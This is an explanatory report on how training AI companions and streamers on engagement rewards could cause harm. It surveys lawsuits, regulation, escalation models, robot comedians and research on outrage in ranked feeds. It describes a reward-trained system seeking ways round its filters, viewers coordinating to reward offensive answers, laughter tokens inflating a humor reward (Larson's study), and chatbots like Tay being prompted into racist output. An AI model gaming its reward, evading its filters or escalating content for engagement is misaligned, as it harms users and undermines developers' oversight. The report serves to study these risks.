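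Companion apps have so many users that lawsuits over suicides are weak evidence of whether an app raises or lowers the risk. If an app has 20 million users, drawn from a population in which 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 2,000 of its users would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect. A 5 per cent rise or fall in risk would mean 100 more or 100 fewer deaths, and the public might see a handful of lawsuits in either case. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million users, that is over a million people a week, many of whom were presumably in distress before they opened the app.

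Comparing an app's users with everyone else doesn't solve the problem, because vulnerable people may be more likely to choose a companion. Imagine that a tenth of the population has a suicide risk of 50 in 100,000 and the rest a risk of 5 in 100,000, which gives an overall rate of 9.5. If people in the high-risk group are three times as likely to install the app, they make up a quarter of its users, and the rate among users is

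(0.25 × 50) + (0.75 × 5) = 16.25 in 100,000.

That is 71 per cent higher than in the population, although the app in this example does nothing.

Even when a chatbot clearly made things worse, the cause may have been its prompt or its imitation of human writing rather than training on engagement. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. This suggests that rewarding long conversations could cause harm indirectly, by leading more people into conversations where a dangerous reply is more likely, even if the reward never favours such replies.

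### Records that would help

Companies hold most of the evidence that could distinguish between these explanations.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The rewards used to train each version, with their weights | Whether the company rewarded length, return visits or spending at all |
| A/B test results and the reasons for each release | Whether engagement decided which version users got |
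| Saved copies of the model before and after each stage of training | Whether a stage made dangerous replies more common |
| The user's full chat log, with the model version, prompt and stored memories | What else could have produced the reply |
| A random sample of other users' conversations | How common such replies are |

Saved copies of the model from before and after training on engagement would be the most useful evidence. An expert could give both copies the conversation up to the point just before a dangerous reply and generate 1,000 replies from each. If 4 of the earlier copy's replies were dangerous and 40 of the later copy's were, the training would have made such replies ten times as common in that situation. If the figures were 38 and 40, a plaintiff would need to look for another cause. Neither result would show that the reply caused the death. Showing that would require evidence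 about the person's life.

In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on engagement, retention, its models and its internal policies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) reports that the coalition has 42 attorneys general. The documents could show what the company rewarded its models for, but testing the effect of those rewards would also require access to the models.

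### Which laws reach the reward?

Lawmakers have moved faster than the courts. The rules below all affect companions. Some regulate what a company tells users, others how the chatbot behaves, and others what the company is trying to achieve.

| Measure | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026; annual reports due from 1 July 2027 | Say that the companion is an AI if users could be misled; have a protocol for suicidal users and publish it; remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours; take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content for them |
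| New York's AI companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Detect suicidal statements and refer users to crisis services; remind all users, at the start and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human |
| China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | Do not induce emotional dependence; remind users after two hours of continuous use; let them leave easily; do not offer minors virtual partners or relatives |
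| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Orders sent to seven companies in September 2025 | Answer the commission's questions |
| European Union's AI Act | Ban on harmful manipulation since 2 February 2025; disclosure duty since 2 August 2026 | Do not manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm; tell people they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious |

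Under these California and New York statutes, a company could lawfully train a companion for adults with minutes of use as its only reward, as long as it displayed every required notice and referred suicidal users to a helpline. New York's definition of a companion mentions remembering users in order to "facilitate ongoing engagement", but only to identify which products the law covers. The penalties are for failing to carry out the listed duties. They run up to $15,000 a day in New York, and injured users who sue in California can recover at least $1,000 per violation. Neither law clearly covers an AI streamer, which interacts with most viewers through a shared chat.

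Two stricter proposals in California failed. As first introduced, SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. A company could hardly have complied while training its chatbot to maximise minutes of use, but legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a second bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put engagement ahead of certain safety protections.

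China's measures come closest to regulating the purpose of the system. Under the December 2025 draft, providers must not design systems with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. The draft didn't mention watch time or spending as rewards, and a company could argue that it aimed for enjoyment and that dependence was an accident. That defence would be weaker if the regulator found that the company rewarded watch time, knew that some users could not stop, and carried on. The measures also require separate consent before a provider trains on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, which could limit the data available for a reward model whatever its goal.

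The European ban covers manipulative techniques that have the "objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's decisions, if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Rewarding a system for watch time is therefore legal in itself, but a system that learned harmful manipulation from that reward would be illegal, even if nobody had intended it. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission recognises that training on human feedback can teach a system manipulative techniques, and gives the example of a game that uses AI to keep children playing compulsively through personalised, unpredictable rewards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The threshold for significant harm is high, though, and a companion that deprives each of a million users of half an hour of sleep might not meet it.

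The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry collects information but doesn't restrict what companies can do. The commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, develop characters and test for harm to children. Their answers could reveal whether any of them uses engagement as a training reward, if the commission publishes the answers or relies on them in a case.

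The states' lawsuits could restrict rewards more directly than most of these laws, because the states are asking courts to order changes to ChatGPT as well as impose penalties. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement over teenage social media addiction. A similar agreement could bar OpenAI from training on time spent or return visits, but it would not apply to other companies.

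## Escalation in live entertainment

Escalation means that a performer has to do more and more to keep getting the same response. It can take three forms, which can occur separately. Content gets more extreme when a streamer's insults become crueller or their horror stories gorier. Acts get riskier when someone who used to climb trees on camera starts climbing cranes. Payments grow when viewers have to give $50 for the attention that $5 used to buy.

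An AI streamer can say things that get its channel suspended, and it can put people in danger even though it has no body of its own to injure. Neuro-sama has driven a toy electric car with human streamers on board. A dare to a guest or viewer could also be dangerous.

A comedian whose material gets darker over ten years may have found something she wants to say. If audiences still enjoy her early routines when she revives them, she has developed as an artist and didn't need to escalate. A single shocking moment isn't escalation either, because more extreme ones may not follow.

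Rising totals do not necessarily show escalation, which would mean that each viewer was paying more for much the same thing. In three record-breaking rushes of subscriptions, Neuro-sama's channel gained 84,904 on 1 January 2025 (including more than 18,000 from a promotion for the video game *Valorant*), 118,989 on 23 December 2025 and 126,273 on 5 January 2026. But the channel's following had also grown, so the average viewer may have paid no more than before, and another attempt at the record four days later fell well short.

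### A simple habituation model

One possible cause of escalation is habituation, in which people respond less to something as they get used to it. The model below assumes that this happens, and its numbers are invented. The response to a stream is its intensity minus the level the audience is used to:

response = intensity − accustomed level.

After each stream, the accustomed level moves a fifth of the way towards that stream's intensity. Suppose it starts at zero and the streamer wants a response of 10 every time. Each stream raises the level by 2, so the next stream has to be 2 points more intense.

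| Stream | Intensity needed for a response of 10 | Response if intensity stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 18 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 28 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 48 | 0.1 |

This streamer only wants to keep the response she already has. A system trained to maximise the response would have no incentive to stop at 10. In this model a more intense stream always gets a bigger immediate response, so the system would learn to go as far as its filters allowed, even if the audience never got used to anything. Habituation makes streams at that limit less rewarding over time, which gives the system an incentive to look for ways round the filters.

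Streamers can take breaks instead of escalating. Suppose a calm stream, with an intensity of 0, gets no response but does no damage. Once the accustomed level has reached 8, a streamer can alternate indefinitely between streams of intensity 18 and calm ones, and get a response of 10 to each intense stream. The accustomed level rises to 10 after each intense stream and falls back to 8 after each calm one. A system rewarded for one stream at a time would never learn to do this, because the calm stream earns nothing, but it might learn if the reward covered several months.

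New viewers also limit escalation. If newcomers who aren't yet used to any intensity replace a quarter of the audience after each stream, the intensity needed for an average response of 10 eventually levels off at 16. Regular viewers, who give much of the money, turn over more slowly, so turnover would limit escalation less in a system rewarded for donations.

The escalation model fails completely when people come for comfort or routine. A bedtime story, for example, doesn't need to be more frightening than last night's. Ye and colleagues concluded that Neuro-sama's unpredictability attracts fans but its consistent personality keeps them loyal. The AI sitcom *Nothing, Forever*, a parody of *Seinfeld* that ran continuously on Twitch, angered its fans by changing familiar characters. "To a lot of people, we murdered these characters," its creators said in 404 Media's *'This…Is Horrible'*. A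 system trained on the response of such an audience might learn to change as little as possible.

### Human performers as reward learners

Escalation also requires a performer who learns from the audience's response, as people do to some extent. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether people time their posts much as laboratory animals time their lever presses for food.

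In their model, posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. In a simple version, the effort costs C/τ when the wait is τ, and waiting costs R × τ, where R is the average rate at which likes arrive. The total cost is lowest when

τ = √(C/R),

so someone who starts getting four times as many likes should wait half as long between posts.

The researchers fitted a version of the model that learns R from experience to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than one in which likes made no difference. Instagram users waited about eight hours (18 per cent) less between posts when likes were frequent than when they were scarce. In an experiment, 176 people shared memes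 for 25 minutes while the researchers controlled how many likes they got. The participants waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when likes were scarce.

This is good evidence that likes affect how often people post, but the study did not test whether people change what they post. Lindström and colleagues also cite research in which people whose posts were rated badly later wrote worse ones, which is the opposite of what reward learning predicts.

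The study suggests that performers, as well as audiences, may drive escalation. Each like seemed to matter less to people with many followers, perhaps because they had got used to likes. If so, they might take bigger risks to get the same satisfaction. But the finding comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show that anyone became harder to satisfy over time. An AI system doesn't tire of likes in this way. Its training may compare each reward with a running average, but if calm replies get the highest rewards, the system will still learn to be calm.

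### What money does to live streams

In *I Love the Feeling of Being on Stage, but I Become Greedy*, Wang, Lee and Fu (2019) interviewed 13 people who performed on live-streaming platforms where viewers send digital gifts that streamers can exchange for money. The streamers had worked out ways of performing and talking to viewers specifically to earn gifts. The content they considered their best did not necessarily earn the most, and focusing on gifts sometimes made their shows worse or less varied.

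On one such platform, gifts cost between one cent and $3,700, and a public list ranks viewers by how much they have given. Some Chinese streamers also belong to guilds, which manage their shows and pay them according to the gifts they bring in. A streamer in a guild may have to follow its strategy for earning gifts whether or not she has learned anything from her own audience.

*You Watch, You Give, and You Engage* (2018), another study of Chinese live streaming, found that viewers who sent gifts influenced the content more than those who didn't. This influence doesn't have to lead to escalation, because viewers can also pay for something quieter, such as an old song.

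Larger payments are not automatic either. Most tips are small and a few are extremely large. *The bright side of emotional extremity* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) draws on competitive arousal theory to help explain this. According to the theory, rivalry excites people into spending more than they otherwise would, as in a heated auction. If this were the main effect, one large tip should lead to others.

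*Crowding-Out in Content Monetization Under Pay What You Want* (2025) reports the reverse from a field experiment on a popular Chinese platform. Researchers sent automated viewers into some streams to tip random amounts at random times. The broadcasters looked happier after the extra tips, but the real viewers tipped less, chatted less and left sooner. The effect was mainly among people who had tipped heavily before the experiment. The researchers suggest that these viewers care about status and may lose interest when someone else gets the attention.

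This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that people who receive a gifted subscription on Twitch are more likely to give one. However, the Twitch viewers had received something themselves, while the Chinese viewers only watched a stranger pay the broadcaster. A system trained on tips might therefore learn to encourage gifts between viewers but play down large donations.

### Audience capture

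Audience capture occurs when the audience's rewards gradually reshape a performer. The writer Gurwinder Bhogal popularized the idea in a 2022 essay, *The Perils of Audience Capture*. His main example was Nicholas Perry, who performs on YouTube as Nikocado Avocado. Perry first made videos about vegan life and playing the violin, then switched to eating enormous meals on camera. His audience grew as the meals and emotional outbursts became more extreme.

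In September 2024 Perry revealed that he had lost about 250 pounds while posting videos he had recorded earlier, and said that he had been playing a character. Viewers therefore can't tell from the videos whether his audience changed him or he worked out what it would watch. In either case he had a reason to make each video more extreme than the last. Interviews like those by Wang and colleagues are better evidence of what performers are thinking, though streamers may not know, or want to admit, how much their audience has changed them.

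An AI streamer could go through a similar change without having a private self to lose. Its developer could also restore an earlier version in a few minutes, an option human performers don't have.

### Robot comedians

Researchers have built robots that adjust their acts to live audiences. In an early example, Heather Knight's small humanoid robot told jokes written by people, estimated how much the audience had enjoyed each one, and used the estimate to choose the next. It listened for laughter and applause, and spectators also held up red or green cards.

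A later robot, described in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018), learned from individual listeners. It had 108 jokes of three types, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds, some of which it could combine. It used a camera and a microphone to estimate how likely the listener was to be smiling or laughing. The reward was the average of the two estimates from the punchline to the end of the joke. The robot tried each category of action once, then mostly chose the one it expected to earn the highest reward, but chose at random about one time in ten.

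Twenty-four students each watched two sessions of 25 actions, one with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose at random. Over both sessions, learning made no clear difference to how amused people were. In the first session, the 12 people watching the learning robot were considerably more amused than the other 12. In the second session, the people watching the random robot were more amused, apparently because first impressions carried over. The first-session result is encouraging for the method, but 12 people per group is a small sample.

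The learning robot narrowed its act instead of making it more extreme. In 88 per cent of its sessions it used one category of action at least seven times, compared with 17 per cent for the random robot. Some people found the random robot funnier, which the researchers attributed to its greater variety. A reward for laughter can therefore make an act repetitive, at least over 10 to 15 minutes. Escalation was hardly possible, because the robot could only choose from material people had given it.

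The roboticist and stand-up comedian Naomi Fitter wrote jokes for a robot called Jon and recorded 32 of its performances at comedy venues. Fitter reports in *What's the Deal With Robot Comedy?* that the robot was significantly funnier when it waited for laughter to die down before going on. It could also follow a joke with a celebratory or an apologetic line, depending on how loudly people had laughed. These lines improved the audience's initial response to jokes about 80 per cent of the time, but did not make whole performances funnier.

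Fitter also mentions that R-rated robot jokes are "reliably funny, if not particularly creative". A system that writes its own material and is rewarded for laughter might well learn to tell more of them. Whether it would then need to make them steadily cruder depends on how quickly audiences get used to them, which neither of these experiments was designed to measure. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of live AI comedy, suggests that audiences at such shows may have been responding partly to the novelty of the premise. That part of the response would presumably fade after a few visits, however good the jokes were.

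### Viewers who steer on purpose

Many viewers of AI streams try to direct the performer as well as react to it. Most of the paid messages to Neuro-sama were attempts to direct the show. Ye and colleagues argue that paying an AI streamer buys some control over what it says next, whereas paying a human streamer mostly buys attention.

Viewers can also provoke extreme remarks with free messages. Mein-MMO's *Viewers extract terrible statements from AI streamer on Twitch* reports that in the first few weeks, viewers seemed to enjoy asking Neuro-sama as many controversial questions as possible. One asked about the Holocaust, and a clip of the character doubting that it had happened got more than half a million views on Twitter. Vedal told Kotaku that such remarks came from the system's attempts to be witty about whatever the chat said. On that account, the viewers' questions and the instruction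 to be funny were enough to produce the remarks, and no reward was involved.

If the audience's response were also the reward, the same viewers could make the change last. They would ask a provocative question, wait for the model to give an offensive answer, then fill the chat with messages or send money. Training would make offensive answers more likely, even to people who had asked nothing provocative.

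This would not take many people. Neuro-sama's chat averaged about 445 messages a minute in the broadcasts that Ye and colleagues logged. If 50 viewers each sent ten messages in the minute after every offensive answer, they would more than double the reward for giving one. Influencing donations would take even fewer people, though they would have to pay. Those broadcasts had about 41 paid messages an hour, so a dozen viewers who each sent one an hour could account for more than a fifth of the total.

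Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack. Repeating a message on request requires no learning, so Tay is a better example of coordinated prompting than of a corrupted reward.

Viewers could also corrupt a reward accidentally by laughing. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) trained a language model to be funny in simulated office conversations. A second model played the audience, and part of the reward depended on its probability of laughing next. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply typically multiplied that probability by more than 500, whatever the reply said. Larson therefore removed laughter from the trained model's lines before scoring them.

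That did not fully solve the problem, because laughter from the other person in the conversation also raised the score. A language model assigns laughter a higher probability when the preceding text contains laughter. If the developer of an AI streamer scored its jokes this way, with the chat included in the text, a few viewers typing "lol" could raise the score of an unfunny line. Larson then removed the forms of laughter on his list from everyone's messages, but the list missed others, such as the emoticon "xD".

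He found these weaknesses by deliberately testing the reward, and saw no sign that the trained model had learned to exploit the ones that remained. The model also did not become much funnier. In the final run, its overall score, which also covered staying on topic and not repeating itself, rose clearly, but predicted laughter rose by less than the target he had set in advance.

### Suspensions and a doubtful AI stream

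Platforms have suspended AI streams for offensive material, but no public evidence suggests that anyone trained the systems to escalate. Twitch suspended Neuro-sama's channel for two weeks in January 2023 for "hateful conduct", though its creator, Vedal, said he was not sure of the specific reason. Kotaku's *AI VTuber Banned For Hateful Conduct, Now Undistinguishable From Real Twitch Stars* (2023) said that some viewers tuned in largely to watch the character go off script, and predicted that the ban would make it more popular. When the channel returned, Automaton's *AI VTuber Neuro-sama is back from its Twitch ban* said that the character's risky remarks had both raised concerns and contributed to its popularity.

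The follower counts are less clear. The channel gained over 92,000 followers in the 30 days before the ban, or about 3,000 a day. It grew from almost 100,000 followers when the ban began to nearly 140,000 by 4 February, or about 1,700 a day, even though it was offline for two weeks of that period. If a developer used new followers as the reward, the ban would count as a success compared with no growth, but as a setback compared with the previous month.

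The stand-up routine that got *Nothing, Forever* suspended in February 2023 looks more like escalation. The show's main character, Larry Feinberg, complained that nobody was laughing, then suggested a series of transphobic and homophobic jokes. "But no one is laughing, so I'm going to stop," he concluded, according to Vice's *AI-Generated 'Seinfeld' Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit*. In the script, a comedian turns to stronger material because his audience has stopped responding.

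But the silent audience was part of the script. The show's staff said they had switched to an older model, Curie, that evening because OpenAI's most capable GPT-3 model had failed, and that their moderation tools did not work properly with Curie. The model may just have been imitating failing comedians in its training text.

Ocho reports that when the human streamer N3on announced his AI version in September 2026, he asked viewers, "don't make me do anything that can jail me". He evidently expected them to try, or hoped the idea would attract them. He said the stream would run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but later denied that it was AI at all. In November, *Man Sentenced To Almost Four Years In Prison For Using AI* (Grayson, 2026) still described it as an experiment with an AI version of N3on. Until someone establishes what was running the stream, it can't be evidence of how AI streamers behave,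 let alone of how training changes them.

### Did YouTube lead viewers to more extreme videos?

The best-studied claim about automated escalation concerns recommendations. In a 2018 article in The New York Times, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube seemed to recommend more extreme versions of whatever people watched. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism. She argued that this happened because YouTube's algorithm was designed to keep people watching.

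*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 72 million comments on political channels and found that many people who commented on white-nationalist channels had previously commented on milder ones. This is evidence that viewers moved towards more extreme channels, but it doesn't show that recommendations caused this. When the researchers followed YouTube's recommendations without logging in, they could reach the most extreme channels through recommended channels but not through recommended videos.

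Ledwich and Zaitsev (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Extremism*, finding that recommendations favoured mainstream channels over radical ones. They too collected recommendations without logging in, so neither study could measure what YouTube recommended to people based on their viewing history.

Later studies used real viewing records. For *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) followed more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found no evidence that recommendations systematically drove people to far-right videos. Viewers often arrived from other websites, and what they watched on YouTube resembled what they read elsewhere. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a smaller sample in 2020. Most people who watched extremist channels already held strongly resentful views about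 race or gender, and many subscribed to the channels or followed links from outside YouTube.

In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, so studies of later periods can't show what the earlier system did. However, the change can't explain all the findings of little effect, because most of the records in the 2021 study come from before it.

Experiments with automated accounts have had mixed results. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained accounts on videos with different political leanings and then had them follow recommendations. As they did so, the accounts, especially right-leaning ones, saw somewhat more recommendations from channels the researchers considered problematic, though these made up a few per cent of recommendations at most. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave automated accounts the histories of real users.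 Accounts that then followed only the recommendations watched less partisan content, on average, than the users went on to choose.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations were pushing large numbers of ordinary viewers towards extremism. They do not rule out an effect on a small minority, especially before 2019. Most of them examine politics, so they provide little evidence about whether YouTube recommends more dangerous stunts to people who like stunts.

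The findings also apply only partly to AI entertainers, because a recommender can only choose among videos that someone has already made. If extreme videos do well, their creators notice and make more, which a study of recommendations can miss. An AI entertainer trained on its audience's reactions would both learn what the audience responded to and produce the show, so it could escalate even if nobody else was making anything more extreme.

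## Outrage as a source of engagement

A performer can also get a stronger response with outrage content, which gives viewers somebody to be angry at. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from social media feeds, so it applies to AI entertainers only indirectly.

### Outrage, criticism and comic insult

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues count a post as moral outrage if the writer is reacting to a violation of their own morals, feels an emotion such as anger, disgust or contempt, and blames someone or wants them punished. Posts expressing sadness or fear don't qualify. On 26,000 tweets, the researchers' outrage classifier correlated only weakly with a classifier for negative sentiment in general (a rank correlation of 0.11), so a developer can't remove outrage just by filtering out negative language.

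Justified criticism can meet all three conditions. If an AI streamer truthfully tells viewers that a game company has been secretly charging children for extra lives, the viewers may rightly be furious. Outrage can also help people cooperate and press for social change. The worry is that a system rewarded for outrage would exaggerate people's faults, or choose whom to criticize, based on how much anger it would provoke.

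A comic insult is not a serious moral accusation. In a staged rivalry, two performers agree to trade abuse, as professional wrestlers do, and most of the audience plays along. Either can turn into outrage if some viewers take it seriously and start harassing the target.

An AI streamer's mockery of its creator is hard to classify as either comic insult or outrage content. Suppose the streamer tells viewers every night that he is lazy and can't fix his own code. They love it, and he laughs along. This is comic insult, because nobody thinks he has done anything that deserves punishment. Then one night the streamer says, in the same teasing tone, that he has been keeping money meant for charity. Some viewers laugh, but others believe it and send him abuse. The joke has become outrage content for those viewers, but a count of messages doesn't distinguish their abuse from the others' laughter.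 If the accusation drew more messages than the jokes about his code, training on that count would make the streamer more likely to accuse him again.

*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that readers see more outrage in people's posts than the writers report feeling. Someone who labels clips of a show without knowing its running jokes might therefore mark affectionate teasing as outrage.

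### How likes affect what people post

Brady and colleagues tested whether approval teaches people to express outrage. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's contested nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about an airline forcibly removing a passenger from an overbooked plane.

People whose outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day they tweeted. At that rate, someone who would have written 40 outraged tweets would write 41. The increase was smaller in people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. The researchers adjusted for how much people tweeted and for the feedback on their other tweets, but this part of the study can't prove that the likes and shares caused the increase.

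Two experiments, each with 120 participants, provide better evidence of causation. Participants chose 30 times whether to post an outraged or a neutral tweet to a simulated network, and had an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them increasingly often. In the second, one group earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead.

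People therefore learned to write whichever kind of post got more likes. They also copied one another. Before receiving any likes, participants who had first scrolled through a mostly outraged feed were about five times as likely to start with an outraged tweet as with a neutral one.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared the tweets Twitter selected with what users said they wanted.

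In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

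| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed were 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the other side than those in the unranked feed. Readers also wanted these tweets less, yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it. This doesn't prove that the angry tweets kept them there longer, because the ranking changed much else, and readers liked its selection slightly better overall.

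The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's feed. But it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents hardly changed, so some people apparently want to see outrage at the other side even on reflection.

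The study has limits. It captured each feed at only one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The third feed also drew on a pool of only about 20 tweets per person.

### Facebook's points for comments and anger

Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to encourage what it called meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to describe the change. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to improve wellbeing by bringing friends and family together. The documents show that the company was also worried about a fall in comments and other activity.

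A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for the relationship between the people involved. Before those multipliers, a pleasant post with 200 likes and no comments would score 200, while a post that started an argument and got 20 likes and ten significant comments would score 320.

Time spent on Facebook fell, as the company had predicted, but comments declined more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. Company researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain told the researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works".

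These are the parties' own explanations, and it suited them to blame Facebook. The head of BuzzFeed, who complained that the ranking rewarded divisive posts, also had a commercial interest in changing it. Still, the complaints came from several countries, and Facebook's data scientists reached a similar conclusion, attributing much of the problem to the weight given to reshared posts, which were unusually likely to contain misinformation and violent material.

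*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook also counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), an employee asked whether this would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

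Facebook reduced the weight of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018, later to one and a half, and finally to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence but were just as active, so rewarding anger had not been increasing activity.

The angry face can explain only part of what went wrong. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At five points each, the angry reactions would have been worth only about 2.1 billion points, or 3 per cent as much as the likes. They mattered mostly on the posts where they were concentrated. The 30 points for a comment probably did more to reward arguments, and comments still earned points after the angry face stopped earning them.

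Penalties for bad posts also sometimes failed because scores had no upper limit. Most posts scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. Halving such a score still left the post at the top of the feed.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

More recent experiments have tested how hostile content affects real users by altering their feeds. Most measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Some also measure engagement, which matters more for what a system trained on audience reward signals would learn.

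*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving politically hostile posts down some people's feeds and adding such posts to other people's feeds. Compared with a control group whose feeds were unaltered, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger while scrolling fell by about five points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about the same amount in the second, but the difference had faded by the final survey.

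The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, which suggests that people responded more to the politics than to the hostility. The Decoder reports that in the revised version, published in *Science* in 2025, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they were slightly more likely to engage with each post they saw. Hostility may therefore have kept people scrolling a little longer without making each post more appealing.

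The largest of these experiments found that the effect on time depends on the platform. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the desktop feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. One favoured constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added reliable news. Averaged over all five, the changes had these effects:

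| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.03 standard deviations |
| Daily time on Facebook | −22 seconds |
| Daily time on Reddit | −12 seconds |
| Daily time on X | +19 seconds |
| Positive experiences that users reported | −0.04 standard deviations |
| Wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for political violence | No significant effect |

At least on X, another ranking kept people longer than the platform's own, so a company that demotes outrage may not lose any watch time. But users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes, so making a feed less divisive doesn't necessarily make it more pleasant.

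Several experiments that changed social media feeds found no effect on polarization. Meta and outside academics altered Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 election, for example by showing the newest posts first or removing reshared posts, and people's feelings about the parties did not change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions in a conservative direction by about 0.12 standard deviations, but it had no measurable effect on affective polarization (hostility between the parties).

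Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. The researchers think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. An AI streamer might face a similar problem. If its feuds had attracted viewers who like feuds, those viewers would still be rewarding feuds after its developer decided to stop them.

Supportive comments can also hold attention. In a survey experiment in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), both supportive and opposing comments made people look at a post for longer, by up to 43 per cent. An encouraging live chat might likewise keep people watching a stream for longer.

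### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write posts that an audience would prefer. This is closer to what an AI entertainer does than feed experiments are, since those rearrange existing posts. El and Zou used two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning in elections and posting about the news.

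For the news task, the model read an article and wrote two posts about it. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on the posts and chose one. The simpler of two training methods, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the post that the majority chose. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict what the simulated people had said about the posts. El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 articles and tested them on another 1,024. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the results for disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

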